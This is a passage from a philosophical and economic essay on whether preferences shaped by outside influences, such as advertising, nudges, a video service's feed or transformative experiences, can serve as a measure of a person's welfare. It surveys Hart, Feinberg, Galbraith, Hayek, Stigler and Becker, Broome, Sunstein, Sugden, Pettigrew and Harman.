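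Hart's argument against moralistic laws makes the difficulty worse. He says that laws against private sexual conduct can cause acute misery, because sexual impulses, unlike the impulse to steal, recur in most people's daily lives, and suppressing them can upset a person's emotional balance. This argument relies on desires that persist whatever anyone does about them, whereas his objection to Mill relies on desires that other people can stir up. He may be right about both, since appetites differ. But then he needs a way to tell the two kinds of desire apart, and a moralist will readily blame conduct he dislikes on bad influences.

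Devlin challenged Hart in a similar way. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, finds many of Devlin's replies to criticism feeble but thinks he attacked Hart's position vigorously. When two offenders do the same damage, courts punish the more wicked one more severely, and liberals do not want to end this practice. Devlin argued that a law with no concern for a man's morals could not punish him for his immorality. Hart replied that what conduct to punish and how severely to punish it are separate questions, but Devlin thought they were a single question that lawyers divide for convenience.

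Feinberg answers on the liberal's behalf that a judge may consider only the kind of blame that attaches to violating other people's rights. A judge who fines a jaywalker more heavily because he crossed the road to ogle a woman goes beyond this. The answer works because it limits which part of morality the court may consider. Hart's paternalism needs a comparable limit on which harms count, but Hart cannot simply use Feinberg's, because a victim who freely consents cannot complain that anyone violated her rights.

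### Ten and Feinberg on impaired decisions

The philosopher C. L. Ten bases the limit of paternalism on how a person decides rather than on the type of harm. In *Mill on Liberty* (1980), he argues that Mill's case for liberty depends on which reasons for interfering are admissible, and that preventing harm to others is always an admissible reason. In the chapter on paternalism, part of which is online at The Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*, he distinguishes a defect in how someone decides from the bad consequences of the decision, and weak paternalism requires both.

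Most of Hart's list consists of defects in how people decide. A follower of Mill can therefore accept most of it without giving up a principle, since Mill himself would seize a man about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe. Ten's distinction also provides a reply to the moralist. Two unimpaired adults who consent to sex in private have made no defective decision, so the weak paternalist has no ground for interfering, whatever he believes about the consequences. Häyry thinks this is a firmer basis than Hart's for accepting paternalism while rejecting moralism, and she seems to be right. However, a weak paternalist can keep the rule about consent that Hart set out to explain only by arguing that people who ask to die are usually impaired, or that courts cannot reliably tell when they are not.

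Ten is less helpful about stimulated desires. The
closest he comes is his discussion of what he calls undue influence. He describes an air hostess who had broken regulations and agreed in writing to let her manager cane her, because the alternative was to lose her job or her flying pay. A court convicted the manager of assault anyway. Ten also cites men who fought duels only because they feared being called cowards, and who gained an honourable excuse when the law banned duelling. These people act unwillingly, so what they do still conflicts with their own desires, whereas the woman who has become a keen baker is willing. Ten expects people whose decisions were impaired to regret them later, but a sufficiently thorough influence removes both the old desire and the regret.

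Ten does recognise this danger in the case of children and people with severe mental impairments. Someone who interferes with them may shape their values to match his own, and they will then approve of what he did. To guard against this, Ten follows the political philosopher John Rawls in asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. According to the Victorian Web's text, they would agree to some interference that prevents harm and protects and develops the capacity to choose.

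Ten uses the device only for people who lack the capacities of normal adults. Hart's sentence suggests that normal adults may need it too, but it would help little in their case. People who do not know their own tastes cannot say whether a life with baking is better for this woman than a life with holidays, though they can agree that nobody should destroy their power to choose.

Feinberg's position is close to Ten's. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) quotes Feinberg's early view that the state may prevent harmful self-regarding conduct only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson explains Feinberg's later, more detailed account, in which a choice is not fully voluntary if it results from coercion, a factual mistake, faulty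 reasoning, an unsuitable emotional state or lack of careful thought. The graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be before others have to respect it.

On this account, a fully voluntary choice faithfully represents the person's stable values and desires. A choice based on a newly stimulated desire may fail this test, because the desire may conflict with what the person stably wants. Once the desire becomes stable, the test protects it. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. Feinberg would not interfere, because he gives authority to the present self rather than the future one. We can add to the example that a tobacco company made smoking look stylish. Unless its advertisements deceived the smokers or clouded their judgement, their choice may still have none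 of the defects Feinberg lists.

Arneson changed his mind about how much a voluntary choice should count. In 1980 he defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and described Feinberg's position as a severe hedging of it. In his later essay he calls absolute opposition to paternalism fanaticism, because an interference may restrict liberty very slightly, as a seat-belt law does, while the good at stake for the person may be enormous. He also doubts that a hasty choice is any less a person's own, since some people are impulsive by disposition. That counts against including inadequate reflection on Hart's list without qualification.

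Feinberg also moved closer to Hart. According to Pope, he at first held that a person's autonomy always takes precedence over his good, but by the end of his treatise he allowed that paternalistic reasons have some slight weight. Both men, however, were arguing about how to weigh a person's good against his choice. This assumes that we can identify his good, and a changed desire is a problem for that assumption.

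### What "artificially" adds

Hart does not explain what it means to stimulate a desire artificially. He can hardly mean that the desire has an outside cause, because nearly every desire does. The word "artificially" suggests a contrast with desires that arise naturally, but a middle-aged man's fixed desires also have causes, only further in the past. For example, he may like cricket because of a schoolmaster, or a brand of tobacco because of a poster he once saw.

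The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had already relied heavily on this contrast in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists usually defend rising production by arguing that it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith replied that in a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It does so actively, through advertising and salesmanship, and passively, because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying. He called this the dependence effect. He argued that we cannot use a want to show that production is urgent if the want would not exist without that production.

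Galbraith illustrated this with a man assailed every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. We would normally applaud his efforts to find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase made them more active, we might wonder whether he would be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that rich societies overvalue additional private goods compared with public services such as schools and parks, which nobody advertises on the same scale.

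Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in a short 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepted that most wants are not innate and that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want things largely because we see others enjoying them. But he argued that this does not make such wants unimportant. Hardly anyone would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, but it would be absurd to conclude that novels satisfy no important want. Hayek thought that Galbraith's argument, if it worked, would show that almost all culture is worthless.

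Hayek added that Galbraith had treated two separate claims as one. What producers make, taken as a whole, helps to form what people want. But this does not mean that any one producer can decide what they will want, because his advertisements are only one influence among many, including his competitors' advertisements.

An online note, *Web 2.0 platforms don't just reveal demand*, attributes to Hayek the stronger view that no principled line separates genuine preferences from manufactured ones. Hayek's argument does not need this view, because he can accept that some wants are manufactured in an objectionable way while denying that Galbraith can infer this merely from the fact that they would not exist without the product.

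Hayek's reply succeeds against that inference, but it does not show that acquired wants *are* important. The example of novels makes this easy to miss because most of Hayek's readers already believed that literature enriches people's lives, and would not have based this belief only on readers coming to want more of it. Heroin users also did not want heroin before anyone supplied it, and many of them come to want more. Since both wants arise only after someone supplies the thing wanted, their origin cannot show that novels are good for people or that heroin is bad for them.

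Hayek's point about particular producers depends more on the facts. It is plausible for a shirt manufacturer whose customers walk past many other shops, but less so for the video service in the two-feed example, which chooses everything the viewer sees for a year and which we have assumed can reverse his taste.

### What a workable line would have to do

Every obvious simple test for distinguishing artificial from ordinary influence rules out some desires that seem perfectly healthy and allows others that seem suspect.

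| A desire is artificial if... | Healthy desire it condemns | Suspect desire it passes |
|---|---|---|
| the person learned it | a love of novels | an inborn liking for sweetness that a manufacturer has inflamed |
| someone produced it on purpose | a love of music that a good teacher instilled | a taste that a company changed by accident |
| someone produced it for profit | a love of a novelist whom a publisher promoted | devotion to a cruel sect whose leaders are sincere |
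| the person did not notice its cause | a liking for the food of one's childhood | a craving for cigarettes in someone who knew the risk |

A workable test for whether an influence is artificial could not depend on whether the observer likes the result. If we call an influence artificial when it leads people to watch clips but not when it leads them to watch documentaries, we have already assumed that documentaries are better, and a moralist can use the same method against any conduct he condemns. The test also could not depend only on whether the person later approves of the change, because the influence may have produced that approval. For the same reason, a lack of reluctance or regret would not be enough to show that the influence wasn't artificial.

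The line would also have to bear on welfare, which is a separate question from whether the influence was fair. A salesman might lie to the woman about the bread machine and so start her on the happiest hobby of her life. He has wronged her, but her love of baking may still be a good guide to what is good for her. Anyone who discounts that love has to explain why the lie makes it a worse guide now, when she knows all about the machine and still loves using it.

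Hart mentioned pressure too subtle to prove in a law court, and a slow change in someone's tastes is probably even harder to prove. A distinction between artificially stimulated desires and other desires would be of little use to a legislator if applying it required a complete history of the person's mind, though a philosopher might still accept it.

Even a line that met all these conditions would only identify which desires to set aside, and we would still need a standard for judging welfare. If we discount the viewer's love of clips because the service produced it, we may want to go back to his earlier preference for documentaries. But he got that preference from his father, who perhaps allowed nothing else in the house, so we would have to apply the same test to the father's influence.

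## Whether fixed preferences lie beneath changing tastes

Tracing the viewer's tastes back through his father, and whoever influenced his father, would end if it reached a preference that no influence had altered. Several economists have argued that people have such preferences. On their view, the viewer may have wanted the same thing all along, such as an absorbing evening, and the year of clips only changed how he could best get it. Anyone judging his welfare could then rely on that unchanged preference, without deciding which of his tastes were artificial.

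### Why economists take preferences as given

Welfare economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices and judge welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied, as Fumagalli (2022) explains in *Preferences versus opportunities*. This method requires stable preferences. Without them, it faces the same problem that arises with the two feeds.

Economists have mostly assumed that preferences do not change. Steedman observes in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* that the standard theory of a whole economy starts from given methods of production, given ownership of resources and given preferences. Many economists reject the first two assumptions and study invention or lobbying, but they are far more reluctant to question the third. Taking preferences as given also has a moral appeal, because it lets a regulator weigh clean air against cheap goods without imposing her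 own idea of a good life.

In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993), Sunstein argues that regulators sometimes cannot take preferences as they are, because the law has already helped to form them. His main example is the economist Ronald Coase's theorem. It holds that if bargaining costs nothing, a factory will pollute just as much whether the law gives it the right to pollute or gives its neighbours the right to clean air, because the two sides will trade until whoever values the right more holds it. Sunstein objects that people often value a right more when the law has given it to them.

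Suppose the factory gains £100 a day by polluting. Its neighbours would pay at most £80 a day for clean air if the factory had the right to pollute, but if they had the right to clean air, they would not sell it for less than £120. So the factory will keep polluting if it has the right, because £80 is less than its gain, and the air will stay clean if the neighbours have it, because the factory won't pay more than £100. Each result is efficient given what people value under that law, just as each feed suits the viewer it has shaped. Part of the gap between £80 and £120 may arise because people can refuse a sum they could never afford to pay. But so far as the law changes what people value, a legislator can't use their preferences to decide who should get the right. Nor can she ask what they would want without any law, since somebody has to hold the right before bargaining can start.

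### Markets full of people who foresee their own tastes

The economist Herbert Gintis thought that endogenous preferences also undermined the usual case for markets. If tastes respond to what people consume, an economy could easily have several equilibria, or sets of prices at which supply matches demand. Gintis argued that a central planning board would have to pick an efficient one.

Albert and Hahnel report this argument in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* and reply that it fails if people know how their choices will change them. In their model, what a person consumes and the work he does in one period change his characteristics in later periods, and his satisfaction at any time depends on both his characteristics and what he is doing. Another function combines his satisfaction in every period into a figure for his whole life. Because he foresees all this perfectly, he can rank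 entire lives, including the tastes he would acquire in each. That ranking does not change, so the standard proofs apply to it. Given the usual assumptions, such as no side effects on third parties, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal (no change could make one person better off without making another worse off), so Gintis's board would have nothing to correct.

Albert and Hahnel admit that endogenous preferences make it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof requires demand to change smoothly with prices, but a long course of music lessons may be worth much more than twice as much as one half as long. In that case, a small change in the fee can move someone from taking no lessons to taking many. They also warn that a close match between what people want and what the economy supplies may show only that people's wants have adjusted to the supply.

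Their theorem does answer Gintis, but it helps the viewer very little, because he did not foresee what a year of clips would do to him. The figure for his whole life also adds his satisfaction as a lover of clips to his satisfaction as a lover of documentaries. That sum assumes a common scale for the two, which Broome showed his preferences cannot provide.

### How a listener acquires a taste for music

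Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that tastes do not change in any way that matters to economics. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They think economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes or prices, including shadow prices, which are not observed in a market.

They find these hidden prices by treating a household as a small factory. People do not ultimately want concert tickets or hours in an armchair. They want things that they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music. Stigler and Becker call these things commodities, and the cost of making one more unit is its shadow price. (These are preferences about ends rather than means, so they are ultimate in that sense.)

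The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change of taste. Let *M* be the amount of music appreciation that a man produces, *t* the time he spends listening, and *S* his musical skill, which grows with the appreciation he has produced in the past. More skill makes each hour yield more. His preferences between *M* and everything else stay the same, and the shadow price of *M* is

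*π* = *w*/*MP* − *A*,

where *w* is the value of an hour of his time, *MP* is the extra appreciation he gets from another hour, and *A* is the value of the time he will save later because listening now adds to his skill.

If we ignore *A*, each hour of listening yields *S* units of appreciation. A beginner has a skill of 1 and values his time at £10 an hour, so a unit costs him £10. He listens for four hours a week and gets four units. Some years later his skill is 2 and a unit costs him £5. If he now wants twelve units, he listens for six hours, and his friends say that he has grown fonder of music. If he wants only six, he listens for three hours, less than before, though he gets more appreciation. His hours rise only if the number of units he wants more than doubles when the price halves.

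With heroin, by contrast, each use lowers a person's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more of the drug. Suppose one dose at first gives ten units of euphoria and later gives five. A user who is content to cut back to eight units now needs 1.6 doses. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his preferences haven't changed. Stigler and Becker call this addiction "harmful", but they mean only that present use reduces later capacity. They think a user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had kept heroin from him.

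They explain habit as a way to save effort. A shopper who returns to the same shop avoids comparing prices again, and an old man keeps to his ways because he has fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Sometimes a person merely lacks information about her own tastes. The paper *Preference Discovery* describes a woman who believes that celeriac tastes bad, tries it, and finds that she likes it.

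Stigler and Becker treat advertising as another source of knowledge, rejecting Galbraith's claim that it creates wants. If a woman buys jewellery for prestige and an advertisement persuades her that a particular necklace will bring her more of it, the shadow price of prestige falls for her. But Stigler and Becker allow that this knowledge may be "real or fancied". If the necklace impresses nobody, she pays for prestige that she does not get. Their account still predicts her purchase well enough, but it gives no reason to think that the advertisement did her any good.

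### What would count against stable tastes

If this account fitted the viewer, the 9 and the 8 would be amounts of one thing, absorption, and we could compare the two feeds by asking which left him producing more of it in an evening. Over a year of watching clips, he learned who the best performers are and how their jokes work, but lost the habit of following an hour's argument. On this account, producing an absorbing evening came to take him little effort with clips and a lot with documentaries.

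Stigler and Becker accept that they cannot prove their thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by whether it yields more useful predictions than its rivals. It predicts, for example, that heavy users will respond little to a tax on a harmfully addictive good but a good deal to a tax on a beneficially addictive one. The music model would be wrong about listeners who spent more and more hours on music as their skill grew but whose demand hardly responded to its cost.

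But the general thesis can survive a failed prediction. A retired pianist might still hear everything in a fugue and be able to explain it to her pupils, but no longer care to listen. Her skill is intact and her time is no more valuable than before, so it seems natural to say her taste has changed. A defender can reply that she has used up some other kind of capital, perhaps her patience for counterpoint. An economist who adds a variable whenever behaviour changes can keep preferences stable whatever anyone does, but then the stability comes from how the economist chooses to describe behaviour. The thesis is a claim about people only if someone measures the skill separately from the liking it is supposed to explain.

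Bowles's test for a changed preference cannot distinguish a new taste from a new skill. The viewer who looks for clips on a friend's television may do so because his taste has changed or because he brought his new skill with him. Stigler and Becker also concede that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their model describes how either attachment would grow once it began.

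### Judging advertising by the old tastes and the new

Even when tastes change, we can still judge welfare if the tastes before and after agree on which outcome is better. Dixit and Norman (1978) took this approach in *Advertising and Welfare* to study advertising that changes what consumers like. They compared outcomes using one fixed set of tastes at a time, so they never had to weigh satisfaction under one set against satisfaction under another. They concluded that firms advertise too much, even by the tastes that the advertising produces, and even if the firms' monopoly profits count as part of welfare.

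For example, suppose a monopoly makes hats for £10 each and sells 90 of them at £20 each, for a profit of £900. It then spends a further £200 on advertising and sells 100 hats at £21. These sales bring in £1,100 above the cost of the hats, so the profit after paying for the advertising is still £900. Judged by the new tastes, the ten extra hats are worth about £21 each, or about £110 more in total than they cost to make. The advertising used up £200, so the net loss is about £90. The company does not bear this loss because its customers pay £1 more for each of the 90 hats it would have sold anyway. Judged by the old tastes, the extra hats are worth at most £20 each, so the loss is at least £100. The extra advertising is therefore wasteful by either standard, though this does not mean that all advertising is.

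Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the argument fails when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman had assumed that, before the advertising, the hats already went to the people who would value them most by the new tastes, which is not generally true. Suppose the campaign turns some customers into enthusiasts and leaves the others' tastes unchanged. Fifteen hats then go to enthusiasts instead of to customers who drop out when the price goes up. If an enthusiast values each of these hats at £30 and a customer who drops out valued it at no more than £21, the transfer adds at least £135, which is more than the £90 loss.

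Shapiro's objection shows only that Dixit and Norman had not proved that firms advertise the wrong amount. It also brings back the difficulty that Dixit and Norman had avoided, because with many customers the two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same campaign. By the old tastes, the transfer of those fifteen hats was a further waste, since they went from people who wanted them more to people who wanted them less.

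Steedman describes a simpler case in which judgments by old and new preferences must agree. One trader has 100 apples and another has 100 loaves, and they would ordinarily trade until each had 50 of both. Instead, the apple seller spends five apples on promotion, which makes the other trader keener on apples and raises their price. The seller ends with 52 apples and 55 loaves, and the buyer with 43 apples and 45 loaves. The buyer has less of both goods than he would have had without the promotion, so he is worse off by both his old and new preferences. Steedman needs special assumptions to get this result, including that the seller wants more of both goods as he grows richer. Still, it is a clear example of persuasion harming someone, whether or not he minds.

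The two-feed example has nothing comparable. The feeds cost the same to supply, and the viewer gets more of one kind of programme and less of the other, so he may have no complaint that holds under both his starting and his resulting preferences.

### Putting the causes of taste into what people prefer

The economists John Harsanyi and Serge-Christophe Kolm looked for shared preferences beneath the ones on which people differ. Kolm reasoned that if two people have different preferences, something must have caused the difference, and he proposed including that cause in the description of the alternatives. Once the description covers everything that could cause people to differ, everyone must rank the alternatives alike. Kolm called this shared ranking a fundamental preference.

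A fixed preference beneath changing tastes would be an extended preference, in Voorhoeve's sense, that everyone shares. Greaves and Lederman (2016) trace the idea to Harsanyi in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. The clip lover and the documentary lover disagree about what to watch tonight, but they might agree about whether it is better to be a clip lover with clips or a documentary lover with documentaries. If so, their agreement would answer the question that we could not answer from the 9 and the 8.

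Broome reconstructs the argument that people's underlying preferences must agree. Everyone's preferences have causes, and anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences. If *x* stands for the things a person might prefer and *φ* for all the causes of his preferences, then a single formula, *U*(*x*; *φ*), describes everyone's preferences. Harsanyi thought that a universal formula for preferences must describe a universal preference.

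Broome replies that the formula describes many preferences, one for each value of *φ*, and does not rank the values of *φ*. If people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age, a formula for their preferences may give higher numbers to older people who have plenty of comfort, but this doesn't mean that anyone prefers being older. Age causes the preferences but is not one of the things they rank. As in Broome's example of addictive comfort, another formula can represent the same preferences and give the older people lower numbers.

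Some things are both causes and objects of preference. A person's education shapes their tastes, and they may also have views about which education is best. But Broome points out that they form those views with the tastes they actually have. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values adding to knowledge. He still prefers this knowing that, as a financial adviser, he would value other things, and he expects he would then have the reverse preference. Kolm seems to think that a person who contemplates a cause of their preferences escapes its influence, which Broome calls a fantasy. Similarly, the documentary lover can be appalled at the idea of being a clip lover even while picturing in detail how much he would enjoy it.

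In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) finds another argument in Harsanyi's work, one that does not depend on causes. If I took on every characteristic of another person, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for him, and the same holds for anyone else who imagines living it. So if each of us prefers what would be better for us, we must all rank such lives alike. Broome accepts everything except the last step. My preference can hardly make one stranger's life better than another's; at most it could indicate which is better, and only if it is rational and informed. But he sees no sign that either the academic or the adviser is irrational or misinformed, and he doubts that every pair of lives has a correct ranking. He concludes that we should give up the doctrine that everything we know about wellbeing comes from preferences.

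His objection also limits what we can infer about welfare from Stigler and Becker's model. In that model, a listener's skill affects how he chooses between music and other goods, but we can't tell from his choices this week whether added skill makes him better off. It would be more informative if he paid for lessons now in order to enjoy concerts later, because that would show that he wants the skill, at least before he has it. The viewer never made a choice like that about clips, because the service made it for him.

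### Rules instead of a measure of welfare

Viktor Vanberg and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker ask what rules would give people's preferences a legitimate role even though those preferences keep changing, instead of looking for a preference that stays fixed. Both belong to the German tradition of ordoliberalism, which holds that a government should mainly set good rules for markets and politics.

Vanberg objects to economists who treat people as places to measure utility. He would base judgments on their choices instead, provided these are voluntary and informed. People can only choose by their present preferences, so it does not trouble him that their preferences will change. In his view, an expert who thinks someone is making a mistake may offer information and arguments but may not overrule that person's choice. He thinks markets and democracies do well if they respond to people's wants as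 those wants change.

The economist Malte Dold doubts that information is enough. He cites an experiment by Halpern and colleagues in which patients with terminal illnesses chose between treatment to extend their lives and care to keep them comfortable. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77 percent chose it, compared with 66 percent when nothing was ticked and 43 percent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the defaults, which had been assigned at random, and invited them to choose again. Only two of 132 changed their choice. Dold infers that the defaults kept influencing these choices even after the patients knew about them. Perhaps some patients had no strong preference and were content to leave the form as it was, but that would also be a problem for Vanberg, who wants to treat such choices as decisive.

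Von Weizsäcker pays more attention to how preferences form. He thinks people tend to favour whatever they are used to, so their acceptance of a change is some evidence that it is an improvement. He looks for sequences of accepted changes that never lead people to want to return to where they started. The viewer's case yields no such sequence, because he would not have chosen a year of clips by his starting preferences, and after that year he would not choose to return to documentaries.

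Von Weizsäcker also accepts that people constantly influence one another's preferences, and he does not want the state to inspect every influence. He thinks a person's preferences remain a fair measure of his welfare as long as nobody has a monopoly on shaping them, and he looks to competitive markets and open public debate to prevent one. This gives us a reason to distrust the video service whatever we think of clips, since we have assumed that it chooses everything the man watches for a year. His condition is also a better reply to Galbraith than Hayek's observation that producers have rivals, because it covers the case where they have none.

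Dold regards this as an advance on Vanberg, but he thinks competition can also make matters worse. Someone who faces too many options may fall back on defaults and chance cues, and later feel that the choices were hardly her own. Following Amartya Sen, he distinguishes the freedom to choose among many options from the freedom to control how one chooses. Controlling how one chooses requires abilities that competition does not supply, such as the ability to examine and revise one's own preferences. He would therefore rather teach people simple rules for managing their savings than enrol them in a plan that exploits their inertia.

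Dold's proposal makes preferences better evidence of welfare in some cases, because a person who can question her tastes is more likely to notice one that is bad for her. However, Dold understands autonomy as a person's sense of being the author of her life, and a strong enough influence may produce that sense along with the taste. Even without manipulation, two people can reflect carefully, hear from many competing sources, and come to love different things. Dold could approve of how both people formed their tastes and still be unable to say which of them is better off.

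## Judging by preferences held before, after, or at both times

Anyone who designs the forms and menus people choose from must decide which of those people's preferences to go by. Thaler and Sunstein advise such designers to nudge, which means changing how they present a choice without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, a cafeteria can nudge its customers by putting fruit at the front of the counter. In *Nudge* (2008), they say they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", so that the designer's tastes don't determine what counts as better.

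Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells out this as-judged-by-themselves test. A nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. Nobody can question people under those conditions, so the designer has to work out what they would answer. Pettigrew adds that the question should be whether the person is glad to have been nudged into the choice, since some people would rather make their own mistakes than be steered into a good decision.

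### When the nudge produces the preference

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, sorts nudges by what the person wanted beforehand. Many people already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks she should join her university's retirement plan but doesn't get round to it. She joins when the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't object. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

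Other people have a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits because he cannot bear the pictures of diseased lungs on the packet. Sunstein thinks Ted's case is hardly more difficult than Luke's, because Ted wanted to stop before he saw the pictures and is glad afterwards that he did.

The test is hard to apply when the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which is cheap but covers less and makes her pay more before the insurance starts. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If her default were Gold, which costs more and covers more, she would prefer that and have no interest in switching either. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation and will do whatever his doctor advises. Gretchen, unlike Mary and Thomas, had an earlier preference. She enjoyed lunches she knew were high in calories, but after her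 employer rearranged the cafeteria she switched to salads, and now she likes them a lot.

Sunstein admits that a designer cannot use the test to decide which plan to make Mary's default. He thinks it still rules out some nudges, because if Gretchen had disliked the salads, the new layout would have failed the test. The test is a weak safeguard against a designer who is good at changing what people like, and Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. For cases like Mary's, he suggests asking directly which plan is better for her, or finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to make an active choice.

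Asking directly requires a measure of welfare that does not come from Mary's preferences. Sunstein can accept this, because he regards welfare as the goal and people's own judgements as a good but imperfect guide to it. His other suggestion is easier to carry out. Suppose the insurer drops the default and 70 out of 100 well-informed customers choose Bronze. Bronze would then be a sensible default for a stranger, but the figure would not show that Mary, who is content with Gold, is one of the 70. This approach would help even less with videos, because something has already shaped the tastes of the viewers who choose actively.

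### Sugden's reply

Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, defends an earlier complaint that Thaler and Sunstein use the test in two senses. Sometimes they mean a judgement that the person herself acknowledges, as when Ted admits that he smokes against his better judgement. At other times they mean the "latent" preferences she would reveal if she were fully informed and made no mistakes. Sugden accepts the test in the first sense but doubts that it covers many cases. The second sense covers a great many, but it requires the designer to reconstruct what the person would want, which Sugden considers plain paternalism.

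Sunstein replies that he and Thaler have always been open about their paternalism, and that self-control problems are common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 percent agreed that they did. Sugden objects that this is a very low standard, and that Sunstein's question began with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices for restraining themselves. His example is a British betting firm whose 2.7 million online users could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts. They locked about 3,000 accounts a week, which Sugden evidently regards as a small number. But if nobody pressed the button twice, nearly 6 percent of users would have pressed it in a year, and some gamblers who need it presumably never do.

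Sugden's more important objection is that a nudge usually changes the context of a choice and leaves the person's preferences as they were. Suppose Thomas's doctor emphasizes the benefits of an operation, and Thomas agrees to have it. Shortly before the surgery, he reads a website that emphasizes the risks and wishes he had refused. Asking Thomas afterwards doesn't settle which choice was better for him, because his answer depends on what he last read. Someone must decide which context brings out his real judgement, and Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences to do this. Sugden sees no psychological evidence that people have such preferences underneath their errors.

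Sugden's account fits Thomas well and may fit Mary. If she moved to a new employer with no default and picked Gold again, that would suggest her preference had changed. If she instead took whatever was at the top of the form, she probably never had a preference between the plans and only disliked paperwork. But the account does not fit the viewer in the two-feed example. He still loves clips at a friend's house, so a year of clips has changed more than the context of his choice.

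### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences with even deeper and more lasting effects, such as becoming a parent, which she calls transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a person who has such an experience learns what it is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and her core preferences or goals change. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definition of the personal change, which includes "substantially revising your core preferences".

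Each change undermines a different way of applying the as-judged-by-themselves test. If we ask a woman before she becomes a parent, she can't be fully informed, because no description would teach her what being a parent is like. If we ask her afterwards, she judges by preferences that parenthood gave her.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for such decisions, because people may be happy with whichever option they choose. They think a direct assessment of welfare might settle which choice is better, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be measured on a common scale. Sunstein had said something similar about Mary's health plan, where much less was at stake.

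Pettigrew discusses a 2019 draft by Paul and Sunstein and draws the harsher conclusion that the test often gives the wrong answer. The test can both leave a choice undetermined and give a wrong answer, depending on what the designer wants to know. If she is choosing whether to nudge someone towards parenthood or away from it, the test permits both, so it doesn't help her choose. If she has already settled on parenthood and only wants to know whether the nudge is legitimate, the test permits it, perhaps wrongly.

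Pettigrew illustrates the error with a case he calls Happy Parent. A woman has no children and is considering adoption. She values a life with children, but slightly prefers to remain without them because she would have more time for her friends and for volunteering, and more money for causes she cares about. She knows from talking to parents that if she adopted, she would bond so strongly with the child that she would come to prefer being a parent. The government nudges her into adopting, and her preferences change as she predicted. When asked afterwards, she says she is delighted. The nudge passes the test, although the government steered her towards an option she did not prefer at the time and relied on the nudge to change her preference.

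### Being glad afterwards

Pettigrew points out that a designer who relies on such approval is using reasoning that Elizabeth Harman had already criticised when people apply it to their own choices. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she will then love the child and be glad that he exists.

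Harman thinks a mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains her child, even while admitting that her life would have gone better if she had waited. The girl's later gladness would therefore not be foolish or misinformed. But the preference is reasonable because the mother loves this particular child, and at fourteen the girl does not love him yet, so the preference will be reasonable later but is not reasonable now.

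Beliefs seem to work differently from preferences. If someone knows that tomorrow she will reasonably believe a bridge is unsafe, on evidence at least as good as today's, she should arguably believe it now. Harman explains that beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same from day to day, whereas what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and what sort of person she has become.

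A simpler diagnosis is that the girl will be glad whichever way she chooses, so her gladness can't be a reason for one choice over the other. Harman grants that something must be wrong with reasoning that supports both conclusions. But people who expect to be glad either way usually infer that they can't go wrong, and Harman thinks the girl can go badly wrong. A person also shouldn't simply pick whatever would make her more glad. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all worse off. She would be intensely glad if she had the child and only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. Harman still thinks she should not have the child. The same doubt would apply to choosing clips for the viewer because they end with a 9 and documentaries end with an 8, even if those numbers were comparable.

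In a note, Harman considers a rule that the philosopher Caspar Hare put to her: nobody may justify an action by a fact that depends on performing it. The rule allows her reasoning about the paper, since she would have wished she had worked even if she had gone to the film. In the two-feed example, it excludes the preferences the viewer would develop under either feed, because he would have each only if he got that feed. That leaves his starting preference, which favors documentaries by 6 to 4. Mary had no starting preference, so the rule leaves no preference by which to judge her case.

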